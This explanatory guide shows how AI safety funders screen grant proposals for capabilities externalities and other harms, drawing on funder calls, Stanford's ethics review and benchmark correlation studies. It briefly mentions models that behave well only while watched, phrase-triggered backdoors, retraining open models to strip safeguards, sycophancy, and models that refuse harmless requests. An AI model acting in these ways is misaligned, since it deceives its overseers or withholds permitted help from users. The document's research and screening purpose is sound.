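# Screening AI safety grant applicants for capabilities acceleration and other harms

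## What the screen looks for and who does it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence under human control and prevent catastrophes from its misuse or failure. Grants from foundations, small funds and, more recently, governments fund much of this work. A careful grantmaker asks whether a proposed project will work and also screens it for harm, which means asking whether it could leave the world worse off than if nobody had done it.

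The two questions need separate answers because the possible losses differ so much in size. A $50,000 grant that achieves nothing wastes $50,000 and some of the evaluator's time, but the harm a grant can do isn't limited by the amount of money given. EA Funds, a grantmaking programme within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), expects most grants from its new AI fund to return little or nothing, and counts on an occasional large success to make up for the rest. Grantmakers call this hits-based giving. It makes sense when the worst a grant can do is achieve nothing, but if projects can do harm, the losses can exceed all the money in the portfolio.

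Small grants can also lead to much larger funding. The funding platform Manifund put $143,000 into a new research group, Timaeus, in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organization that received a $160 million grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) values the original stake at $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's entire budget up to then ($5.2 million). An early grant to a harmful project can attract larger funding in the same way.

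### The basic terms

*Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, as opposed to how safe or controllable they are. A model that learns to write a working accounting program has gained a capability, whereas a model that now stops when its operator tells it to has become safer.

A *capabilities externality* is an advance in AI capabilities that a safety project causes as a side effect. For example, a team might study why a model makes errors in long calculations, hoping to learn when people should distrust it. If the team finds the cause and publishes it, companies could use the paper to train models that calculate better.

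A project is *net-negative* if it does more harm than good, even before counting what it costs. Suppose a group publishes a guide to defending water plants against AI-assisted attacks. The guide would probably be net-negative if two plants used it to improve their defences but a dozen attackers learned a method they had not thought of.

*Downside risk* is the chance that a grant causes harm beyond the money wasted. A lecture series for civil servants will probably go well, but its downside risk might be a one-in-twenty chance of a scandal that makes ministries refuse to work with any other safety group.

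The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant. If a student asks for $30,000 to write up a training trick that a company will release next month anyway, refusing the money prevents almost nothing. (Paying it achieves almost nothing either.)

*Differential progress* means advancing safety more than capabilities, compared with what would have happened anyway. A method that brings reliable oversight forward by a year and stronger models forward by a week would qualify. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) applies the idea in a call for proposals. The company, which releases models that anyone can download, offers up to $50,000 in credits on its training service. Among other things, it asks whether researchers can improve a model's defensive computer-security skills while barely improving its offensive ones. It guesses that detecting and triaging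 flaws helps defenders more, while exploiting flaws and evading detection helps attackers more, and it asks researchers to test this.

A project can have a capabilities externality without being net-negative, and most research that teaches people much about AI systems probably has one. Rejecting every project with an externality would leave little to fund, so the grantmaker has to estimate how large the externality is and how much the project would benefit safety.

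### Routes to harm

The most discussed risk comes from technical research. Studying how models work, or how to make them follow instructions, can produce methods that also make models more capable or cheaper to train. Anyone can copy a published method for free, so the size of a grant is a poor guide to its effect.

Grants can also send money or staff to AI companies. A funder may invest in a company directly, or pay for a course whose graduates take jobs at one. People also move the other way. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), an update from the field's largest funder, suggests that many people at the leading AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects, and announces a programme to fund them.

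Some projects do damage by drawing attention to a dangerous idea. A report on how an AI system might help someone make a weapon may contain only public facts and still lead a reader to the few that are useful for making one.

Screeners also consider reputation. Officials and journalists who have met one AI safety group are apt to judge the others by it, so one grantee's conduct can harm people who had no part in it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, faced this problem in 2026. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), SFF announced a grant recommendation to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, on September 30 and withdrew it on October 3, citing public statements of his that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". An earlier, faster grant to him had already gone out.

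A poor project can also crowd out a better one. If a weak team is funded to run a country's only AI safety course, other funders may consider the country covered, and a stronger team may never apply. This does the most damage where able founders are scarce, and EA Funds believes they are. But scarcity also makes it more harmful to reject a good project by mistake. According to EA Funds, a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs at all.

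### Is faster AI a harm?

The technical route, and the flow of money and staff to AI companies, worry a funder mainly if faster AI progress is itself bad. People who think it is bad mostly argue that safety research, laws and the institutions that enforce them take years to develop, and that more money only partly makes up for lost time. Coefficient Giving similarly observes that its grantees need calendar time to hire and plan. If stronger systems arrive a year early, all of this work has a year less. People also argue that racing may turn a small speedup into a larger one, because a result that puts one company ahead gives its rivals a reason to test less and release sooner.

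Some people inside the companies share this view. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collects expert reactions to commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others had made by September 2026.

Those who disagree point to AI's benefits. Coefficient Giving itself holds, in *Navigating Transformative AI*, that AI could speed up scientific discovery and improve health if people handle it well, and anyone who expects such gains soon must count each month of delay as a loss. Some funders want both speed and safety. Manifund describes Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, as putting more of its AI effort into beneficial uses and faster capabilities, while also funding safety research.

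*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) combines the two sides in an economic model, centered on catastrophe, of an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra computing power for safety can come from customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, or from capability research, which delays them. Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world for longer to whatever risk each level of capability carries, so it does not necessarily make the world safer. Customers also wait longer for better services.

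Gan's results support the sceptics of slowing down more than one might expect. When Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance to 51 percent. When the assumed chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. In this model, nearly all the gain comes from doing more safety research rather than from slowing capabilities. But the starting probabilities are assumptions, and the model limits how long anyone may delay a capability, so it cannot show what a long pause would achieve. It also concerns a whole company's computing power, a far larger scale than a $50,000 grant.

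That difference in scale leads to another objection, that a small grant cannot noticeably speed up an industry this large. The strength of this objection depends on what would happen without the grant. It is strong for a modest improvement to a technique that several companies are already working on, and weak for an idea that nobody else has had. People who raise it also need to explain why the same project is big enough to make AI safer. They can fairly answer that far fewer people work on safety, so an equal contribution is a larger share of the total, but they have to argue this for each project.

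A grantmaker can start screening applicants before it settles this dispute, because even someone who welcomes faster AI can refuse a project that would spread instructions for making a weapon or discredit the field. But the grantmaker should decide which view it takes and write it down. Otherwise, two evaluators who disagree can reach opposite verdicts on the same proposal without noticing why.

### The funders in late 2026

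No central body screens AI safety projects. As of November 1, 2026, Manifund's bulletin profiles thirteen funders, each with its own procedure. The table's figures for the first five funders come from the bulletin, and many are Manifund's estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | The grant's investigator and, typically, one other person |
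| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | Longview for its own fund, donors for the grants it recommends |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 | The funders, on the advice of part-time recommenders |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 | Individual regrantors and donors |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M (as the Long-Term Future Fund) | $4M | 1 | Fund staff |
| Alignment Project (UK) | First round: over £27M in all | No similar round likely | n/a | A coalition of funders with an expert board |

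Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the new name signals that it now works with more donors. By its own count, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. To move this fast, it has shortened its investigations and removed layers of approval. It approved one $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation. A billion dollars a year across 75 people is about $13 million each, and some of those people work in operations, so the screen for a large grant may be the judgement of two busy people.

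Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* describes grant recommendations for people who give more than $1 million a year. Longview also runs a private fund, and its *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spreads the judgement among more people. Twelve part-time recommenders, two of them anonymous, assessed applications for its main 2026 round. Before that stage, an applicant normally needs a Speculation Grant, a quick award from one of about 40 trusted individuals picked by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. These individuals can also stay anonymous, so outsiders may not be able to find out who examined a project. In 2026 SFF also began asking a panel of nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants where people were actively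 disputing whether the good outweighed the harm. This panel is the closest any of these funders comes to a dedicated harm screen, but its members have no veto. They can give a positive or negative opinion or abstain.

Manifund goes furthest in handing decisions to individuals. It gives budgets to "regrantors", who award money on their own judgement, and posts projects publicly. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025.

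The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a British government initiative with partners in other governments, industry and philanthropy. The institute received more than 800 applications to the first round and shortlisted 101. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) announced the first 60 grants and promised a second round. In *The Alignment Project*, the institute now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

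For individuals and very new projects, the main change of the year came in August, when EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. Its outgoing managers had other work they wanted to do, and other funders had moved into the area. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives another reason for the closure. Some of the grants that most excited its author, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy, created legal or reputational risk for CEA, so the author had gradually begun to limit which grants to consider. The author calls this a reasonable trade for CEA to make, but it means the host organization's own risk, as distinct from the risk of harm to the world, affected which projects the fund considered.

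About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and accepts applications at any time.

Many of the people who screen applicants for capabilities acceleration have ties to the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's money. Manifund counts AI company employees among its best regrantors. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism, the movement behind much of this funding, has grown too close to AI companies. But insiders are also best placed to judge whether a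 result would be useful to a company. Coefficient Giving has reduced its conflict of interest by giving away, by default, the shares it acquires when it invests in AI companies, so that it has no stake in the policies its grantees work on.

### The steps of a screen

A full screen has five steps, though a funder that decides within days may take several of them at once.

1. Set the rules: decide which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, and tell applicants through the call and the application form.
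2. Examine the project according to its kind. Technical research, tests of AI systems, investments in companies, training programmes and public outreach each tend towards different routes to harm.
3. Check the applicant, and ask other funders what they know.
4. Weigh the possible harm against the expected benefit, including what the world loses if a good project goes unfunded.
5. Attach conditions to the money where they would help, and follow up after paying it.

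## Rules funders write into their calls and forms

Applicants first see a funder's rules in the call for proposals and the application form. If the call excludes a kind of work, people planning that work can skip applying. A question on the form about possible harm gives the evaluator the applicant's own written account of what could go wrong, which is useful if something does go wrong later.

Most research funders ask only about benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that public funders use phrases such as "public benefit" and "societal needs" in their criteria. Applicants can mention harms too, but they have little reason to. AI safety funders also mostly ask about benefits alone, even though they give money because they fear what AI might do.

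### What applicants read about harm

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research, came closest to a written rule against capabilities work. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), its call for research on safe AI systems, excludes proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. NSF offered $20 million over two years together with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and its partner foundation Good Ventures, and later announced $10.9 million in awards.

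Open Philanthropy asked about harm most directly in its call for AI governance work. That *Request for proposals* lists "Project risks" among its six criteria, meaning whether the applicant has identified the important ways the project could fail or do damage. Applicants should choose risks by size and likelihood rather than list every one, and having risks does not disqualify a project. But applicants first send a short expression of interest, which staff judge mainly on the plan, the track record and the applicant's strategic judgement. An applicant with an impressive plan and serious risks can therefore reach the full proposal stage before staff assess those risks.

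The same funder's technical call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), offered roughly $40 million for work in 21 research areas. Its main page has no question or criterion about harm, and leaves the detailed requirements for each area to a separate guide. In a footnote, the funder hopes the research will help safety keep pace with capabilities. This goal is close to differential progress, but the main page does not ask applicants to show that their project serves it. Some areas carry obvious risks. For example, one of the funder's favourites is new techniques for finding inputs that make AI agents misbehave despite their developers' efforts, which attackers also want.

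The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists five criteria for its Alignment Project: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* mentions "risks" in the criteria only under feasibility, where applicants should consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies". Most people would take this to mean the risk that the project fails. AISI also carries out due diligence checks, which its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes as covering legal registration, finances, fraud and eligibility. A well-run laboratory could meet the criteria and pass these checks while proposing work that would mainly help companies build stronger models. But each funder in the coalition may add its own criteria, so some applicants may face a harm screen that the guidance doesn't describe.

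The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety among other technologies, counts risk in an applicant's favor. One of the five criteria in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) is "High-Risk, High-Reward Potential". "Risk" here seems to mean the chance of achieving nothing, as in hits-based giving, but Foresight doesn't distinguish this from the risk of doing damage. The distinction matters because the call also invites work on automatically discovering software vulnerabilities. A year later, in its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, Foresight says that tools for cooperation can also make collusion and manipulation easier and asks for designs that resist this, but it still has no criterion for harm. Foresight also requires grantees to open-source their code, data and outputs, so they can't use the simplest remedy for a dangerous result, which is to keep it private.

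Thinking Machines Lab likewise treats harm as something to study. Besides the work on defensive skills described earlier, its 2026 call invites research on how far an attacker could get by retraining an open model to remove its safeguards. The selection criteria in Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* cover relevance, feasibility, the validity of measurements, and how easily others can reproduce and apply the method. None concerns harm, and the last one rewards exactly what would help a harmful method spread. Applicants also have a reason to keep quiet. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), they agree that their proposal may become public, so a frank description of how someone could misuse the work might itself spread the idea. (Grantees also license the company to use their results to train and improve its products.)

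The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems and people with different goals can cooperate. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), it tells applicants that it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, because applicants can usually find money for such work elsewhere. The rule probably also excludes some projects with large capabilities externalities, since companies pay for capabilities. It would not exclude a project with no commercial aim in which researchers discover a training trick by accident.

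The table compares the other calls. It leaves out the foundation because its rule on commercial work is about who else would pay.

| Call | Is harm from the project mentioned? | Who must address it? | Does it disqualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, safe AI systems | No, but one exclusion covers safety gained mainly through standard performance | Applicants must show that safety is a focus of the work | Work under the exclusion is out of scope |
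| Open Philanthropy, governance | Yes, as "downside risks" | The applicant | No |
| Open Philanthropy, technical | Not on the main page | Nobody, on the main page | No rule on the main page |
| AISI, Alignment Project | Only "potential risks", under feasibility | The applicant | Only if the plan fails on feasibility |
| Foresight Institute, 2025 and 2026 | Only as a research topic | Nobody | No |
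| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Only as a research topic | Nobody | No |

A funder whose call doesn't mention harm may still examine it, since evaluators can ask about it in an interview or on a form that only applicants see. But then applicants can't prepare for the question, and outsiders have no published standard for judging the screen.

### What the NSF exclusion lets through

NSF's exclusion depends only on how a project would make a system safer, not on the project's other effects. That makes it narrower than a ban on research with large capabilities externalities, which is what some people in AI safety took it to be when they welcomed it.

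Suppose a team wants to make a medical image classifier safer by training it on ten times as many scans. The proposal is out of scope because the safety gain would come from greater accuracy. A second team wants to train a model to recognise whether people are testing it, what software it runs in and what its users can see. The team hopes this ability, which researchers call situational awareness, will help the model recognise when to hand a decision to a person. The exclusion does not apply because no standard accuracy score has to rise, even though the same ability could allow a model to behave well only while people are watching.

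Tools for understanding how a network reaches its answers can pass in the same way, even if engineers would mostly use them to build better models. NSF invited some work of this kind when it wrote in its call that the methods safety may require include ways to improve performance by directly adapting a system's internal logic.

The rest of NSF's review does little to close the gap. Reviewers judge every proposal on its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", and NSF defines both by what the project might contribute. Its examples of desirable impacts include greater US economic competitiveness, so a reviewer could count a capabilities advance in a project's favour. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures might have cared more about externalities, but NSF made the decisions and they could only observe the review.

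Safety research is also hard to separate from work that improves performance. NSF counts robustness, reliability under uncertainty and safe generalization to unfamiliar settings as kinds of safety, but companies want these for commercial reasons too. A team that has found a way to make models work on more kinds of input can truthfully call it robustness research.

Still, a reviewer can apply the exclusion from the proposal alone, without forecasting who will use the results, and it stops applicants from presenting any accuracy improvement as safety work. NSF reinforced it by requiring separate sections on the safety plan and on how the team would validate it, and by returning unread any proposal that lacked them. A broader rule against work that would help capabilities more than safety would cover the situational-awareness project. But reviewers would then have to make a forecast that experts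 often disagree about, whatever measure of the externality they use, and would wrongly reject more proposals. The NSF wording is a good first filter, but it does not screen for harm.

### An exclusion, a score or a question

Funders can write a rule about harm in three main ways, and applicants can game each of them.

With an exclusion, the funder names work it won't pay for. This takes almost no effort to run and warns people off before they apply, but it can't distinguish a slight externality from a huge one. Applicants get around it by redescribing the project. Under NSF's wording, they could put a robustness measure in the title and present the accuracy gain as a by-product, since "primarily" is open to interpretation. They could also send the capabilities half of the project to another funder. An evaluator can test for this by asking what the project would still achieve for safety if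 standard performance did not improve.

A scored criterion allows for degrees of harm, but the funder then has to decide whether a high score elsewhere can make up for a low score on harm. AISI requires applicants to pass all five of its criteria, so a high score on one can't make up for failing another. A funder could add harm as a sixth criterion under the same rule. If the funder averages the scores instead, an exciting project with a small chance of disaster may still score highly overall.

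Under Open Philanthropy's governance criterion, evaluators mostly score how well the applicant understands the project's risks rather than how large they are, so a thoughtful applicant with a dangerous project could do well. The easiest way to game the criterion is to pick one respectable, medium-sized risk whose remedy is already in the budget. The instruction to prioritise discourages long lists, but evaluators will notice that the worst risk is missing only if they have thought about the project's risks independently.

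A free-text question can bring out facts that only the applicant knows, for example that early experiments also made training cheaper. But applicants can argue that every harm is unlikely, bury a serious risk among trivial ones, or paste in a standard paragraph, which a language model can now write in seconds. An applicant who describes a real danger may also lose the grant to one who keeps quiet about the same danger. A funder can reduce this problem by promising that naming a risk won't by itself get an application rejected, as Open Philanthropy does, and by keeping the answers confidential.

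A funder should probably combine these methods. It can publish a short list of work it would never support, then ask all other applicants about harm and set a minimum standard for their answers. The best evidence on how such a question works in practice comes from a university.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe a process at Stanford University that made AI research funding conditional on a written statement about harm and a panel's review of it. They built it because the usual ethics boards do not cover such harm. Under US rules, those boards must protect study participants and should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

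Applicants to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) submitted the statement, typically about a page long, with their proposal. In the first part they described the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. In the second they proposed principles for reducing those risks and explained how their design followed them. The institute judged the proposals on merit as usual and forwarded only the ones it wanted to fund.

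At least two members of a faculty panel then read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from elsewhere. They commented on it and privately rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying projects and decided which teams had to reply. The panel's chairs handled the correspondence, partly so that panel members could criticise colleagues anonymously. The institute released no money until the process was over. The panel could recommend refusal as a last resort, but the institute made the final decision.

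In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six for large grants and 10 of the 35 for small ones, or 39 percent of the total. It sent three of the small ones back more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

In their early statements, applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, which illustrates the gaming problem. The organisers responded by adding the second part of the statement, which required applicants to say how they would address a risk as well as how likely it was. Any funder could easily copy this improvement.

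It doesn't settle every case. One team was building models to interpret satellite and similar data, and admitted that authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance. It argued that such governments already had the data to train their own models, so the project would add little. AI safety researchers use the same counterfactual argument to defend capabilities externalities. Panel members replied that this assumed the governments would prefer other data, and that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but they let the project proceed without asking for an answer. The panel asked more of a team working on stress sensors for workplaces, which had promised only to take privacy seriously. After a meeting and further correspondence, the team agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. That is a real commitment, but a modest one for a technology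 that employers could use to monitor their staff.

Of the 35 lead researchers on small grants, 23 answered a survey about Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. Bernstein and colleagues report that 58 percent said the process had influenced the design of their project. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 37 to 77 percent, because so few people answered. Everyone was willing to go through the process again, although 37 percent of those whose proposals passed the first time would do so only if they had to. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could point to a concrete change. One said the team might rebuild its whole project around privacy. Some wanted more guidance, and a medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

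Panel members raised new issues on 26 of the 35 small projects, which may be the most useful result for anyone designing a form. In those cases, the applicants had written about harm but left out something that an outside reader considered worth mentioning. A funder that relies on the applicant's statement alone should expect similar gaps.

The evidence consists mostly of researchers' own opinions, with no measurements from before the review and no comparison group, and some people had chosen this grant programme because of the review. Nobody tested whether the projects went on to do less harm. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), earlier studies of the ethics reviews that AI conferences run looked at single review rounds, or at ethical practice in general, and didn't examine whether the reviews changed the research. When the organisers sorted the Stanford panel's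 concerns into 14 themes, misuse was among the most common, but none of the themes was faster progress in AI capabilities, so an AI safety funder could use the same procedure but would have to write its own questions.

Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to NSF that the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80 percent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. A template with examples and specific questions, such as what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions, had replaced the near-blank form. One team was building software to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and the examples made them realise that someone could use it to design poisons. The team offered to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool. When the panel pressed for more, the team consulted government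 and industry and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. The letter includes no figures on refusals or on how many projects changed, so the first-year survey is still the main evidence of the review's effect.

### Who should read the answers

The letter was part of a wider argument about who should judge harm. A 2022 US law gave NSF two years to start requiring ethical and societal considerations in proposals. According to PolicyRisk's *§19052 Research Ethics* (2026), applicants should describe any foreseeable risks to society or state that there are none. Applicants in a hurry may be tempted to choose the second option. The deadline passed in August 2024, and late that year NSF was still collecting opinions on how to build this into its reviews.

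Stanford HAI recommended adding one or two reviewers with the right expertise to NSF's existing panels, and having them ask how the project might harm society and whether the team is qualified to assess those harms. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, disagreed in its *Washington Update*. It noted that NSF picks reviewers for their knowledge of a scientific field, and that they may lack the expertise to judge harm. FASEB preferred a separate process that would be the same for every proposal.

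Capabilities externalities make this choice harder, because judging them takes the field knowledge that ordinary reviewers have. An ethicist might spot a privacy problem but miss that a new training method would save a company millions. Specialists would see it, but they may share the applicant's enthusiasm or work for the company. A sensible compromise is a technical expert who looks only for harm and has no part in the merit decision.

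This kind of review need not take much work. Stanford's panel read only the proposals that the institute already wanted to fund, so its workload depended on the number of likely grants rather than applications, and the exchange with researchers took one to two weeks. Even a fund with one staff member could send each likely grant to one outside reader before paying.

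## Judging whether a research project would speed up AI capabilities

A technical expert who reads proposals only for harm still has to know what to look for. In most technical safety research the likeliest harm is a capabilities externality, and four questions help to find one:

1. If the project fully succeeds, what will an AI developer be able to do that it can't do now?
2. Would a developer with no interest in safety adopt the result for profit?
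3. Would someone else find it soon anyway?
4. Does safety gain more than capabilities do?

Suppose two teams each ask for $120,000. One wants to train models to catch mistakes in their own reasoning, so that people can rely on the answers. The other wants to detect hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it reads a certain phrase.

It helps to describe a successful result without the word "safety". The error-catching team would give developers a model that can finish longer tasks, while the backdoor team would give them a scan that leaves a finished model no more capable than before. If the reviewer can't think of anything new that a developer could do, the other questions hardly matter.

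Profit matters because it affects how fast a result spreads. Companies would pay for error-catching immediately. They might also pay for the backdoor scan, as they do for antivirus software, but it wouldn't make their models stronger. Commercial appeal therefore counts against a project only when companies would be paying for the extra capability.

Companies are probably working on self-correction already, so the grant might bring both the extra capability and the safety benefit forward by only a few weeks. A reviewer should make applicants estimate both using the same assumption about what would happen without the grant.

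The comparison between safety and capabilities is the hardest part, and it has attracted the most research.

### The relative-safety test

The usual starting point is the test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) of whether research improves safety relative to general capabilities, such as reasoning and accuracy on typical tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a smarter model avoids some accidents but can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. If a method raises a safety score by making the model smarter, it may not make the world safer. The evidence of a safety benefit is clearer if the score rises while general ability stays the same. They suggest that more cautious researchers avoid advancing general capabilities at all.

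Safety and capabilities have no common unit, so a reviewer can't literally calculate the "safety-capabilities ratio" that Hendrycks and Mazeika talk of improving. The reviewer can compare a method with the default trend. If ordinary models gain two points on a safety test for every point of accuracy, a method that adds one point of accuracy and six of safety beats the trend by four points. A method that adds three points of accuracy and six of safety only matches the trend, so a developer could have got the same safety by building a better model in the usual way.

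Hendrycks and Mazeika make this comparison for anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike its training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection without adding much accuracy.

The test is broader than the NSF exclusion, which considers only how a project makes a system safer. But it requires results, and a grantmaker has only a proposal. The grantmaker can still ask the team which capability scores it will report next to its safety score, and how much it expects each to change. Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers that a reviewer can reuse, though no single answer is meant to be decisive. Researchers name one way the work would hasten general capabilities and say whether capabilities researchers already work on the same task. They also say whether the work would help with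 any of a long list of general goals, including reasoning, planning, efficiency and following clear instructions.

### Measuring how far safety scores follow capabilities

Many applicants promise to raise a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether such scores measure anything besides general ability. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, so it extends the relative-safety test rather than checking it independently. The paper lists researchers' wish to appeal to grantmakers among the causes of safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains as safety gains.

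They started with 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and arranged the results in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they found the first principal component, *PC₁*, which is the set of weights on the benchmarks that spreads the models out as much as possible. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total:

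capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ

This single number captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the capability results for the 26 chat models in the study. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. This correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 100 percent if both measures rank them identically, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −100 percent if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

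Here is the calculation for five invented models, two capability tests and two safety tests, with all results in percent except the capabilities score.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capabilities score | Truthful answers | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.87 | 30 | 55 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.58 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.50 | 40 | 35 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.79 | 60 | 60 |
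| E | 90 | 80 | 2.15 | 75 | 50 |

When there are only two capability tests and they rise together, the first principal component weights them equally. Each model's capabilities score is therefore the sum of its two rescaled results, divided by √2. The models rank A, B, C, D, E from weakest to strongest.

The truthfulness test gives almost the same order, except that B and C are swapped. For five models without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/120, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. B and C are each one place out, so Σ*d*² = 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90 percent. For resistance to attacks, Σ*d*² = 26 and the correlation is −30 percent. A team that promised better scores on the truthfulness test could deliver them just by using a stronger model, but that wouldn't work for resistance to attacks.

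Five models are far too few for a real study. A random truthfulness ranking would still give a correlation of at least 90 percent, positive or negative, one time in twelve.

The next table shows some of the real results. Ren and colleagues arranged every score so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
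| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
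| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" treats a safety benchmark's correlation with general capabilities as low if it is below 40 percent. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average. The paper found that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability.

A high correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, so a grant to work on it may add little. If the correlation is strongly negative, the problem gets worse as models improve, which is a good reason to fund work on it. The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. For example, calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration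 error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

But these figures describe benchmarks across many models, and a grant pays for a method. The Brier score works well enough to compare two calibration methods on the same model, because the model's accuracy then changes little. The high figure for GPQA shows that the raw score doesn't measure safety. A method for helping non-experts catch a model's wrong answers isn't shown to be capabilities work by being tested on GPQA questions, although Ren and colleagues think many such methods are. An applicant can largely meet the objection by promising to keep the model fixed and report capability scores before and after. The grant agreement should include this promise, because Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often stopped following such norms once a benchmark became popular.

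### What later studies add

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding but complicates it. The study tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusing harmful requests was an exception, and models that refused more of them also refused more harmless requests.

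*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found the same trade-off in a study of 134 models. It reduced eight safety benchmarks to three underlying abilities. One of these abilities had the tests of refusal at one end and a test of excessive refusal at the other. A team can therefore raise a refusal score by making the model stricter, without making it smarter or better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A low correlation with capabilities wouldn't reveal this, so a reviewer should ask for scores on both kinds of test.

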